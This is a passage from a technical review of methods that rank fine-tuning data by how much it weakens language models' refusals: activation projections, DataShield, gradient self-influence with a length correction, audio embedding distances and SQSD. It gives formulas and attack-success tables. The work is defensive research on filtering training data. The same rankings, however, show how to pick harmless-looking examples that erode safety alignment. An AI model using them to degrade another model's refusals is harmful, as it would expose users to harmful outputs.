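where $\nabla_a \ell$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and each $J$ is a matrix of derivatives that records how the activations on one input respond to the parameters. The next step is to treat $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top$ as the identity too. Finally, they replace the loss gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer, on the assumption that training pulls the activations from one toward the other.

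The derivation shows why the score can work without gradients, but it sets the product $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top$ to the identity. This product describes how far a parameter change made for one input carries over to another, so the score assumes that this happens in the same simple way for every pair of inputs.

The experiments suggest that the assumption fails when training data and test questions are very different. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on mixtures of normal and deliberately bad data, such as wrong medical advice, insecure code and flawed math solutions. They ranked the examples by how much each was predicted to raise a trait such as "evil", then retrained without the top-ranked ones. Projection scores beat standard influence functions on datasets close to the test questions, such as medical advice and harmful opinions. On the flawed math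 solutions, the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and a simpler version without the subtraction sometimes missed the bad examples altogether.

The correlations between the scores support this. The scores that use a vector generally agreed more with each other than the gradient-free ones among them did with influence functions. Even the two gradient-based methods, one aimed at a vector and the other at particular outputs, correlated with each other at only 0.37 to 0.45 on every dataset except the medical one. Kowal and colleagues conclude that vector-based scores and influence functions measure different kinds of influence. These tests concern a malicious persona and data that is half bad by design, so they are indirect evidence about harmless data and refusals.

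The subtraction didn't always help. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations with about 2–3% toxic content, the version without it gave the best result. A base model trained on only the 5% of examples ranked safest this way scored 67 on instruction following, the same as one trained on everything, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### DataShield: projecting onto a compliance direction

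Zhang and colleagues built their method, DataShield, on the observation that benign fine-tuning mainly makes models more compliant. They used 100 harmful requests from Pure-Bad, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. At each layer $l$, the compliance vector is the average activation over the harmful answers minus the average over the refusals:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \left[ \bar{h}_l(a_i) - \bar{h}_l(r_i) \right]$$

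Here $a_i$ and $r_i$ are the harmful answer and the refusal for request $i$, and $\bar{h}_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, averaged over the tokens of the response.

To choose the layer, they measured how cleanly this direction separates answers from refusals. Their compliance-aware score (CAS) is a ratio of variances:

$$\text{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^\top S_l^{\text{inter}}\, v_l}{v_l^\top \left( S_l^{\text{inter}} + S_l^{\text{intra}} \right) v_l}$$

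The matrix $S_l^{\text{inter}}$ measures how far apart the two groups' averages are, and $S_l^{\text{intra}}$ measures the spread within each group. Multiplying by $v_l$ on both sides keeps only the variation along the compliance direction, so the score is the share of that variation that comes from the difference between answering and refusing. For example, if two answers project to 3 and 5 and two refusals to −1 and 1, the group averages are 4 and 0 and the overall average is 2. The variation between groups is $2 \times (2^2 + 2^2) = 16$, the variation within them is $4 \times 1^2 = 4$, and the CAS is $16/20 = 0.8$.

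The highest scores came at layers 14, 14 and 19 of Llama3, Llama3.1 and Qwen2.5. LARF used a completely different test and selected layers 13, 13 and 18 for the same models. The two results may match exactly, because LARF uses the output of its chosen layer, and Li and colleagues number that output as the next representation. This agreement is good evidence that something specific to refusals happens at this depth.

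DataShield then scores each training example by its compliance shift, a projection difference along $v_l$ scaled to length 1. The score is the average projection of the training response's activations minus the projection of the activation at the prompt's last token. Zhang and colleagues used this last-token activation in place of the activations of the model's own answer because generating an answer to every prompt would be slow.

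They justified the shortcut by showing that, across seven datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, the average shift of a set of responses correlated strongly with GPT-4's rating of their compliance ($r > 0.9$ for all three models). But GPT-4 was rating the text of the responses, so the correlation is not direct evidence about the ASR after training. A high correlation was also to be expected, because each dataset included both acceptances and refusals, which the compliance vector was built to tell apart, and for Alpaca and Dolly these were stock phrases such as "I cannot comply with that".

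The training experiments are a much better test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores and, separately, on the 1,000 with the lowest. They compared DataShield with LARF, bidirectional anchoring and two other rankings. One used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to estimate the probability that each example was unsafe. The other, GradSafe, pairs each prompt with the response "Sure" and compares the resulting gradients with those of unsafe prompts. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, in percent, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Each cell gives the result for the top 1,000, then the bottom 1,000.

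| Model and data | Random | Llama Guard 3 | GradSafe | Bidirectional anchoring | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, Alpaca | 36.75 | 43.75 / 18.75 | 30.50 / 36.50 | 51.25 / 30.00 | 50.50 / 1.25 | 63.75 / 1.50 |
| Llama3, Dolly | 37.00 | 82.50 / 66.75 | 77.50 / 65.00 | 79.25 / 55.50 | 81.50 / 9.50 | 91.00 / 2.00 |
| Llama3.1, Alpaca | 26.25 | 40.25 / 18.75 | 9.00 / 43.00 | 28.50 / 4.00 | 38.25 / 0.00 | 47.00 / 0.75 |
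| Llama3.1, Dolly | 21.50 | 40.75 / 55.25 | 66.00 / 37.25 | 75.75 / 31.50 | 82.75 / 5.50 | 84.75 / 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 26.25 | 44.25 / 27.50 | 27.75 / 33.50 | 37.25 / 12.25 | 45.25 / 0.00 | 45.50 / 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 26.75 | 80.00 / 51.00 | 53.75 / 54.00 | 72.50 / 46.50 | 76.00 / 19.25 | 83.50 / 10.20 |

DataShield's top-ranked examples did the most damage in all six settings. Its lead over LARF ranged from 0.25 to 13 points, and for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca, LARF's top examples did slightly more damage on the other two test sets, HarmBench and HEx-PHI. More impressively, training on DataShield's lowest-ranked examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from its level before fine-tuning (9.5% to 12.75%) in every case but one. LARF did nearly as well on Alpaca. The gradient methods were much worse at finding safe data, especially in Dolly.

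Safety classifiers flag almost none of these examples, but small differences in the probabilities that Llama Guard assigns still helped to find damaging ones, particularly in Dolly. Dolly is not entirely harmless, and one example that DataShield ranked as high-risk explains how to fake a fever to skip school. Llama Guard was poor at finding safe data, and the 1,000 Dolly examples it rated safest did more damage than random ones for all three models.

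The figures for random selection from Dolly may be too low. Li and colleagues got 55.25% for Llama3 with the same number of random Dolly examples and very similar training settings, against 37.00% here. The comparisons between methods are therefore more reliable than the gaps over random selection. Zhang and colleagues also tested SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the data. They report the same figures for its top and bottom examples in nearly every case, so we can't tell from these results whether its ranking works.

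### Filtering with DataShield

Zhang and colleagues also ran the removal test, on 10,000 random examples from each dataset. They dropped the 2,000 that a method ranked as riskiest and trained on the rest. The ASR on DirectHarm4, in percent, was:

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filtering | Bidirectional anchoring | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 17.75 | 15.00 | 14.25 |
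| Llama3, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 78.50 | 62.50 | 60.00 |
| Llama3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 52.00 | 39.50 | 32.50 |
| Llama3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 71.50 | 50.25 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 60.25 | 34.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 56.50 | 52.25 | 51.25 |

Removing a fifth of the data with DataShield cut the ASR by more than half for Qwen2.5 on Alpaca and by nearly half for Llama3.1. These effects are far larger than those Li and colleagues found when they filtered coding, medical and math data, perhaps because general instruction data contains more of the examples that the scores are good at finding. Models fine-tuned on the filtered Dolly data still answered about half or more of the harmful requests.

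The comparison lacks a control that removes 2,000 random examples, although removing them would probably have changed little. There also seem to be copying errors, because on all three test sets the results for bidirectional anchoring with Llama3 on Dolly are identical to those for Qwen2.5 on Dolly with no filtering. The results cover only safety, so they don't show how much the models' usefulness suffered.

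### Which embedding space predicts damage in audio models

Speech data makes it possible to separate different kinds of similarity, because a harmless recording can resemble a harmful one in what the speaker says or in how it sounds. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* compares embeddings (vector representations) from several encoders to see which best predict the damage from fine-tuning.

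The study used three models: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. In each, an audio encoder converts sound into vectors for a language model. The researchers froze the encoders and trained only the language model, using LoRA. They scored each recording by its cosine distance to the nearest harmful request, without comparing it to refusals, and trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the data.

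They measured distance in four ways. The internal distance used the model's own encoder. The semantic distance used text embeddings of the transcripts. The acoustic distance used WavLM, an encoder that mostly captures the speaker's voice and the recording conditions, and the mixed distance used Whisper, a speech recognizer that captures both words and sound. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, with the requests converted to speech, after training on the closest quarter of 6,083 spoken factual questions. A classifier from the HarmBench project judged whether each attack succeeded.

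| Model | Before | Random 25% | Internal | Semantic | Acoustic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 58.08% | 87.12% | 34.62% | 33.08% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 14.81% | 20.19% | 2.88% | 21.35% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 30.09% | 9.42% | 23.46% | 30.09% |

The internal and mixed figures for Qwen2.5-Omni are the same because its encoder is Whisper. The best predictor differed between models, and the researchers attribute this to what happens between the encoder and the language model. Qwen2.5-Omni passes Whisper's output straight through, so details of the sound reach the language model. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses its encoder's output first, and fine-tuning it on data selected by sound made it slightly safer than before. Kimi-Audio uses two encoders, one of which discards much of the detail about the speaker.

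The broad conclusion is plausible, but the finer rankings are shaky. For Audio Flamingo 3, the mixed distance beat the semantic one by about a point with 25% of the data, but the semantic distance was 9 points ahead with 75%. Random selection was also erratic, giving Kimi-Audio an ASR of 2.88% with half of the data and 32.69% with three quarters. The harmful anchors were the same AdvBench requests used in the test, which probably made every distance look more predictive than it would be for new requests. On SafetyBench, another test set, the selection that took Kimi-Audio to 87.12% raised the ASR only from 14.16% to 26.30%.

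Further experiments show that closeness in meaning doesn't determine the outcome by itself. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on transcripts of its semantically closest quarter gave an ASR of 2.12%, compared with 20.19% for the recordings. With Qwen2.5-Omni, transcripts did more damage than recordings (16.35% against 9.42%). Adding café noise to Kimi-Audio's most damaging selection left the words unchanged but reduced the ASR from 87.12% to 0.96%, and traffic noise reduced it to 18.46%. The same content can therefore be harmful or harmless to train on depending on how it reaches the language model.

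The distances are hard to interpret. The recording closest to a request for help hacking into a corporate network was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed. All the harmful requests came from a single speech synthesizer, so some of the measured closeness may reflect synthetic speech rather than harm.

Training instead on the most distant recordings kept Audio Flamingo 3 below its original ASR in every test. It mostly did the same for Kimi-Audio when distance was measured semantically. It did not protect Qwen2.5-Omni, whose ASR was 5.19% after training on the semantically most distant quarter, the same as after training on a random quarter.

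### What the scores cost to compute

Activation scores take much less compute than gradient scores. Li and colleagues timed several methods with Llama3.1 on all of Alpaca, using Nvidia A100 chips. Zhang and colleagues did the same with Llama3 on 10,000 Alpaca examples, using the less powerful L40.

| Method | All of Alpaca (A100) | 10,000 examples (L40) |
|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.5 hours, 1 GPU | 0.17 hours, 1 GPU |
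| DataShield | not tested | 0.5 hours, 1 GPU |
| Bidirectional anchoring | 3 hours, 4 GPUs | 3.5 hours, 1 GPU |
| GradSafe | 5.3 hours, 1 GPU | 6.5 hours, 1 GPU |
| SEAL | 6 hours, 8 GPUs | 40 hours, 2 GPUs |

LARF used about a twentieth of the GPU time that bidirectional anchoring did in both tests, and DataShield used a seventh. Zhang and colleagues criticize LARF for the computation needed to find its layer, but in their own measurements LARF took a third as long as DataShield. For Llama3, LARF's layer search tests 21 layers at four scaling factors on 110 requests. This takes about 9,000 very short responses, and a developer has to do it only once per model. DataShield's layer search takes less computation because it needs activations for only 200 responses.

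Having the model write its own answers makes the comparison considerably slower. Kowal and colleagues found that 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with a plain projection, 142 seconds with the full projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. At those rates, 50,000 examples would take about 48 minutes with the plain projection, two hours with the projection difference and 16 hours with influence functions.

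## Gradient size and response length

The scores described so far compare each example with a set of harmful answers, so they depend on which answers the developer chooses. Guan and colleagues avoided the need for reference data by looking for outliers. They reasoned that refusal training makes safe text familiar to a model and leaves harmful text outside the familiar range. A harmless example that also falls outside this range might move the parameters unusually far and weaken refusals. Their score uses only the size of an example's gradient, and that size turned out to depend heavily on the length of the answer.

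### Self-influence

One training step on an example $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by about the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. Setting $z' = z$ gives the effect of a step on the example's own loss:

$$\ell(z; \theta) - \ell(z; \theta') \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla \ell(z; \theta),\ \nabla \ell(z; \theta) \rangle = \eta\, \lVert \nabla \ell(z; \theta) \rVert^2$$

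Self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, $\lVert \nabla \ell(z; \theta) \rVert^2$. It is small when the model already predicts the answer well and large when the model assigns the answer a low probability. Garima and colleagues had used the same quantity to find mislabeled training data.

Self-influence depends only on the length of an example's gradient, so two examples with equally long gradients get the same score even if one makes refusals more likely and the other less likely. The score can therefore predict damage only if the harmless examples with large gradients mostly make refusals less likely.

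Guan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 examples with the highest self-influence in Dolly and, separately, in Alpaca. Both models gave clearly more harmful responses than models trained on 100 random examples. But over 90% of the selected examples had very short answers. In one, the question is which Henry Mancini record won a Grammy in 1961, and the whole answer is "Moon River".

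### Why short answers score high

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* attributes this pattern to how training averages the loss over a response's tokens. In Dolly, the 1,000 shortest answers (4 to 9 tokens) had losses between 2 and 12, while answers of 40 tokens or more mostly had losses between 1 and 4. The first token is hard to predict because a response can begin in many ways. In a short answer, the end marker is also hard to predict because the model gives a higher probability to more text. If these two tokens each had a loss of 5 and every other token had a loss of 1, the average would be 3 for a four-token response and 1.16 for a 50-token one. A higher loss usually comes with a larger gradient.

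Guan and colleagues tested whether short answers are also more damaging by training models on 100 random examples from each of several length ranges, then giving them the illegal-activity requests in HEx-PHI. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model's responses very harmful and sharply reduced how often it refused. Guan and colleagues attribute this to refusal training acting mainly on the first few tokens of a response, since a short answer trains only those tokens.

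However, the resulting model also answered in a few words. After training on one-token answers, it replied to a request for an addictive medicine with just "Cocaine." It also became less useful in general. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions scored out of 10, the original model scored 5.40. After training on the examples with the highest self-influence, it scored 1.58 with Dolly and 1.60 with Alpaca.

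Training on short answers does not always produce a high ASR. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports that Qwen3-8B had an ASR of only 1.82% after training on 1,000 Dolly examples whose answers averaged three tokens. This was the lowest ASR among five groups sorted by answer length, and ASR showed no consistent relationship with length. The two experiments used different models, training settings, test requests and judges. The difference in judges may matter especially, because a one-word reply isn't a refusal but may contain little harmful content.

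### Adding length to the score

Guan and colleagues wanted to stop short answers from dominating the ranking, so they added a term for the number of tokens in the answer, $\text{len}(a)$:

$$\text{score}(z) = \log(\text{self-influence}(z) + 1) + \log(\text{len}(a) + 1)$$

They took logarithms because self-influence typically ranged from 100 to 1,000,000 in their data, while length went up to only about 1,000. They argued that if they simply added or multiplied the raw numbers, self-influence would dominate. But a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this score ranks examples in exactly the same order as

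$$(\text{self-influence}(z) + 1) \times (\text{len}(a) + 1)$$

The logarithms therefore balance length and self-influence the same way multiplying them would. For all but the shortest answers, doubling the length raises an example's rank about as much as doubling its self-influence.

Three made-up examples show the effect, using natural logarithms:

| Example | Self-influence | Answer tokens | First term | Second term | Score |
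|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 3 | 11.51 | 1.39 | 12.90 |
| B | 20,000 | 60 | 9.90 | 4.11 | 14.01 |
| C | 1,000 | 500 | 6.91 | 6.22 | 13.13 |

Self-influence alone ranks the three examples A, B, C, but the corrected score ranks them B, C, A. C now ranks above A even though C's gradient is a tenth as long as A's, which makes its self-influence a hundred times smaller.

Whether this correction is fair depends on how the gradients of individual tokens combine. When training averages the loss over $T$ tokens, the example's gradient is the average of the $T$ token gradients. If the token gradients had similar sizes but unrelated directions, the squared norm of their average would shrink in proportion to $1/T$. Multiplying by $T$ would cancel this and leave the typical squared norm of one token's gradient. If they all pointed the same way, averaging would not shrink them, and multiplying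 by $T$ would favor long answers. Real text is probably somewhere in between, so the corrected score may well favor long answers somewhat.

The examples on Guan and colleagues' project page fit this reading. One answer copies a long reference passage about Bronze Age Greece almost word for word. Copied text is easy to predict, so the answer's length is probably a large part of why it was selected. "Moon River" is still on the list, so a large enough gradient can outweigh the length term.

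This score therefore also uses length to favor examples that leave the model able to write detailed answers, which is a separate goal from estimating how much each example weakens refusals. A score that controlled for length would compare each example with others of similar length.

### How the corrected score performed

Guan and colleagues compared the corrected score with bidirectional anchoring by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples selected with each method. The table gives the average harmfulness of the model's responses to HEx-PHI, rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 5, and its MT-Bench score, which measures usefulness. Standard deviations over three runs are in parentheses.

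| Training data | Harmfulness: Alpaca | Harmfulness: Dolly | Usefulness: Alpaca | Usefulness: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 (0.08) | 1.21 (0.11) | 3.61 (0.15) | 2.91 (0.25) |
| Whole dataset | 1.38 (0.16) | 1.61 (0.29) | 3.92 (0.45) | 3.36 (0.24) |
| Bidirectional anchoring | 3.52 (0.08) | 3.40 (0.26) | 4.06 (0.25) | 4.01 (0.33) |
| Corrected self-influence | 3.47 (0.26) | 3.71 (0.10) | 3.85 (0.16) | 3.48 (0.27) |

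The corrected score found examples about as damaging as those found with reference data. It was slightly behind on Alpaca and slightly ahead on Dolly, but three runs are too few to make either gap convincing. The model trained on the anchored selection was more useful on both datasets. The length correction did fix the worst problem with uncorrected self-influence, its low usefulness scores of 1.58 and 1.60, which more than doubled. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, harmfulness was 3.22 with the corrected score, 3.05 with bidirectional anchoring and 1.63 with random examples.

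These results concern only the very top of the ranking. When Guan and colleagues trained on larger selections from Dolly, up to 2,000 examples, the damage gradually fell, which suggests that the score is less informative further down. The quintile tests in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also suggest this, since the ASR did not fall steadily from the group ranked riskiest to the group ranked safest in any of six combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, the ranking was nearly backwards, with an ASR of 2.91% for the riskiest group and 25.82% for the safest.

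### Leaving out examples with large gradients

Gradient size can also guide filtering. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each example's gradient. This is the square root of self-influence, so it ranks examples in the same order as the uncorrected score. They trained two models separately on the 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 random ones, and the 3,000 with gradients closest to the median length. The table shows the ASR on AdvBench, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

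| Model | Before fine-tuning | Largest gradients | Random | Closest to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Bach and colleagues then built a filter that works during training. In each batch it drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, then keeps the 20% of the batch with gradients closest to the median. The filter depends on the model's current gradients, so it doesn't predict before training which data will weaken refusals. It also made training about 50% slower. They tested it by training models on four datasets in turn (Dolly, GSM8K, medical exam questions and reading comprehension). Averaged over the four stages, the ASR for Qwen2.5 was 10.2% with the filter, 31.1% with random selection and 36.7% with ordinary training. For Llama-3.1 the figures were 18.3%, 31.9% and 44.2%.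 Accuracy on the tasks was about the same with the filter as with ordinary training.

Keeping the smallest gradients was even safer than the median filter, with an ASR of 8.4% for Qwen2.5 and 13.3% for Llama-3.1, but task accuracy was 0.8 and 1.9 points lower. Bach and colleagues conclude from two experiments that the damage rises steadily with gradient size. They tested the largest gradients only on Dolly and the smallest only in the four-dataset sequence.

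One possible explanation is that large gradients cause large training steps. To test this, they used gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient but keeps every example. The best setting reduced the ASR for Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%, and they conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps. This test is weaker than it looks because they trained with a version of the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so undoes much of the effect of shrinking them all.

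Bach and colleagues suspect that examples with large gradients partly reverse refusal training and pull the model back toward its pretrained state. Models trained on the examples with the largest gradients produced outputs closer to the pretrained model's than models trained on examples with median gradients. The evidence from gradient directions was weaker. In parts of the final layer, large gradients pointed slightly more toward the pretrained weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.119 against 0.104 for median gradients in a Qwen2.5 model and 0.104 against 0.102 in Llama-3.1. There was no difference in the middle layers.

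Length is a simpler candidate. Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 Dolly examples by gradient size and found that answer length changed along with it:

| Gradient size | Average gradient length | Average loss | Average answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
| Moderate | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| Large | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

Many of the examples with large gradients were classification tasks or questions with a short factual answer. An aligned model tends to write at length, so these answers differ from its usual output even when their content is ordinary. The filter therefore removes mostly short answers, and Bach and colleagues didn't compare it with a method that selects examples by length alone. Their results are good evidence that this filtering protects refusals, but they can't show whether gradient size gives a developer any information that a word count wouldn't.

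### How other scores handle length

Scores that compare gradients by raw inner product have the same problem, so He et al. and Xia et al. normalized theirs. The ten-token limit in gradient matching also reduces the effect of length, since a 300-token answer contributes no more tokens than a ten-token one.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a score that compares the parameter change from each example with the changes produced by training on harmful data and on safety data. It scales the change separately for each weight matrix, so a few matrices with large updates can't dominate the total. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B by splitting Dolly examples into five groups of 1,000, from riskiest to safest, with and without the scaling:

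| Score | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With scaling | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Without scaling | 13.09% | 31.64% | 41.27% | 16.91% | 0.55% |

Without scaling, the group ranked riskiest had the shortest answers, averaging 12 tokens, and did less damage than any of the next three groups. The researchers compared per-matrix scaling only with no scaling, so the test doesn't show whether it works better than scaling the whole gradient once.

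Scaling removes the effect of response length on a gradient's size but may not remove its effect on the gradient's direction. A short answer's gradient comes largely from its first token and its end marker, so the gradients of short answers could still resemble one another. Reddy and colleagues checked for a leftover length effect after removing the fifth of a large instruction dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. In six of the dataset's 11 main subsets, the removed examples were 20% to 40% shorter than the kept ones. In three they were 3% to 5% shorter, and in the other two they were 3% and 11% longer. Reddy and colleagues conclude that their method does not just pick short examples. The last two subsets support this, but the removed examples still tended to be shorter overall, and a test that matched removed and kept examples by length would be more convincing.

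## Scores built from reference training runs

Gradient matching and LARF measure only the aligned model, using a small set of anchors. Other methods first train one or more reference models on harmful, safe or ordinary data, then estimate whether training on each example would move the model toward a harmful reference or a safe one. These methods use more information about how refusals break down, but a developer has to do a lot of training before scoring anything.

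### Danger and safety directions

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduce a score called Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation (SQSD). It needs two kinds of reference direction, which they made for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

To get a danger direction, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 3,000 harmful examples, for ten passes, and subtracted the original parameters $\theta_0$ from the result:

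$$V_{\text{danger}} = \theta_{\text{harmful}} - \theta_0$$

They did this twice for each model, once with unsafe examples from the Aegis collection and once with unsafe examples from BeaverTails. To get the safety direction, $V_{\text{safety}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_0$, they trained the model further on about 10,000 safety preference pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

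The directions were checked by steering, which means adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction to the original parameters and testing the altered model. Each version answered harmful questions from a test set called CategoricalHarmfulQA, and a separate model rated how safe the answers were. The safety score is the average rating, and higher is safer. Adding more of either danger direction lowered the score in all three models. Adding more of the safety direction raised it in Qwen3 and Llama-3.1. Llama-2 already scored above 6, and the safety direction had a predictable effect on it only for $\alpha$ between 0 and about 0.6.

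### Drift during benign fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless data and saved the parameters as training went on. The parameter drift at step $t$ is the difference $\theta_t - \theta_0$, and its projection onto a direction $V$ measures how far the model has moved that way:

$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V \rVert} \right\rangle$$

As Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the projections onto both danger directions grew steadily, and the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. While the danger projection rose from 0 to 6.0, the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, and the score fell below 1.0.

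The danger projections grew for all three models on both Dolly and Alpaca. The late collapse in safety was less consistent, since Llama-3.1 lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. Drift increased with the amount of data. With 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3's projection onto the BeaverTails direction ended at about 8 and its safety score at 3.8. With 50,000 examples, they ended at about 12 and −0.3.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model tolerates moderate drift but fails quickly once it leaves a safe region. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory that also predicts delayed failure. In this theory, the gradients of an unrelated task start out nearly perpendicular to the parameter directions on which safety depends, so the first steps look harmless. The curvature of the loss then bends the training path toward those directions. The two accounts don't match exactly, because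 Qwen3 drifted toward danger fastest at the start. But both imply that a gradient computed before fine-tuning may poorly predict damage that happens thousands of steps later.

The evidence that drift toward danger causes the loss of safety is incomplete. The danger directions came from supervised fine-tuning with the same LoRA size, learning rate and number of epochs as the benign runs, while the safety direction came from DPO. Two supervised runs that start from the same model may well change its parameters in partly similar ways whatever the data. Wang and colleagues don't report a direction trained on another harmless dataset, which would have been a useful control.

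### How SQSD scores an example

If drift toward danger does the damage, an example that pushes the parameters further that way should be riskier. SQSD measures the push from a single training step. A LoRA is the product $BA$ of two small matrices. If $A_0$ and $B_0$ are their current values and $\nabla_A$ and $\nabla_B$ are the gradients of the loss on example $z$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the full matrix by about

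$$\Delta W(z) \approx -\eta \left( B_0 \nabla_A + \nabla_B A_0 \right)$$

The approximation drops a term proportional to $\eta^2$, which is tiny at normal learning rates.

Each layer has seven matrices with a LoRA (four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part), and the researchers call each one a module. For module $m$, the score scales the update to length 1, then subtracts its projection on the safety direction from its projection on the danger direction. The final score adds up the modules:

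$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left[ \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{danger},m} \right\rangle - \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\ \hat V_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle \right]$$

The hats mark directions scaled to length 1. This is bidirectional anchoring with trained directions instead of the average gradients of a few anchors.

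Scaling each module separately can change whether an example looks risky. Suppose a model had only two modules. In the first, the update has length 10 and cosine similarities of 0.1 with danger and 0.3 with safety, a difference of −0.2. In the second, the update has length 1 and similarities of 0.5 and −0.1, a difference of 0.6. The total is 0.4, so the example looks risky. Without scaling, the first module would contribute −2 and the total would be −1.4, so the example would look safe.

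### Which parts of the score matter

Wang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and repeated a quintile test with Qwen3-8B and Dolly, using the BeaverTails danger direction. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on CategoricalHarmfulQA, judged by Llama Guard 3, after training on 1,000 examples from a given fifth of the ranking.

| Version | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
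|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| No scaling | 13.09% | 31.64% | 41.27% | 16.91% | 0.55% |
| Danger direction only | 68.36% | 21.27% | 5.82% | 16.36% | 3.82% |
| Safety direction only | 27.09% | 12.00% | 12.36% | 9.45% | 6.18% |
| Insensitive starting point | 38.36% | 28.00% | 10.00% | 10.91% | 1.09% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that every part of their method is necessary. The case for scaling is strong, because without it short answers crowd the top of the ranking. The case for the safety direction is weaker, because the danger direction alone found almost equally damaging examples and its ranking failed only in the fourth group. A ten-point difference between neighboring groups could be chance, since the table has no repeated runs. In gradient matching, by contrast, the ranking worked only with the refusal anchors.

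The ranking also held at several learning rates, although the amount of damage varied. At $1 \times 10^{-5}$, the riskiest group gave an ASR of only 13.9%, compared with 71.27% at the standard $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

### Choosing the starting point

The last row of the table concerns where in parameter space the program computes each example's gradient. Wang and colleagues look for points with what they call high directional sensitivity, where a small movement along a direction changes the safety score a lot, instead of using the original aligned model.

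For the safety direction, they move from $\theta_0$ along $V_{\text{safety}}$ and measure the slope of the safety score at each position, using points 0.1 to either side. They then pick a steep position, such as $\alpha = 0.2$ for Qwen3. For the danger direction, they use checkpoints from a pilot run, which is an ordinary benign fine-tuning run. With checkpoints 150 steps apart, the sensitivity at step $t$ is

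$$\frac{\text{Safety}(\theta_{t+150}) - \text{Safety}(\theta_t)}{p(t+150) - p(t)}$$

where $p$ is the projection onto the danger direction. The most negative value marks the point where a little more drift does the most harm. For Qwen3 this was step 5,850 of a pilot run on 5,000 Dolly examples. With batches of eight and ten passes, the whole run has 6,250 steps, so the gradients for the danger part of the score come from a model that has nearly finished benign fine-tuning.

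A partly trained model has another advantage when fine-tuning uses LoRA. A new LoRA normally starts with $B_0 = 0$, so the first term of the formula for $\Delta W$ is zero, and the whole update passes through the random matrix $A_0$ in the second term. A trained LoRA doesn't have this bottleneck on its first step.

Before SQSD can score any examples, a developer has to train the model on harmful data, train it again on safety preferences, and run a pilot on harmless data. The developer also has to test the safety of about 40 checkpoints from the pilot and of many steered models. By the end of the pilot, the developer knows whether this kind of fine-tuning weakens refusals. SQSD can therefore predict which examples are responsible before the final training run, but only after this earlier training. This still takes much less compute than retraining without each example in turn. The pilot can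 also use a different dataset from the one being scored. The Qwen3 and Llama-2 scores for Alpaca, for example, came from checkpoints trained on Dolly.

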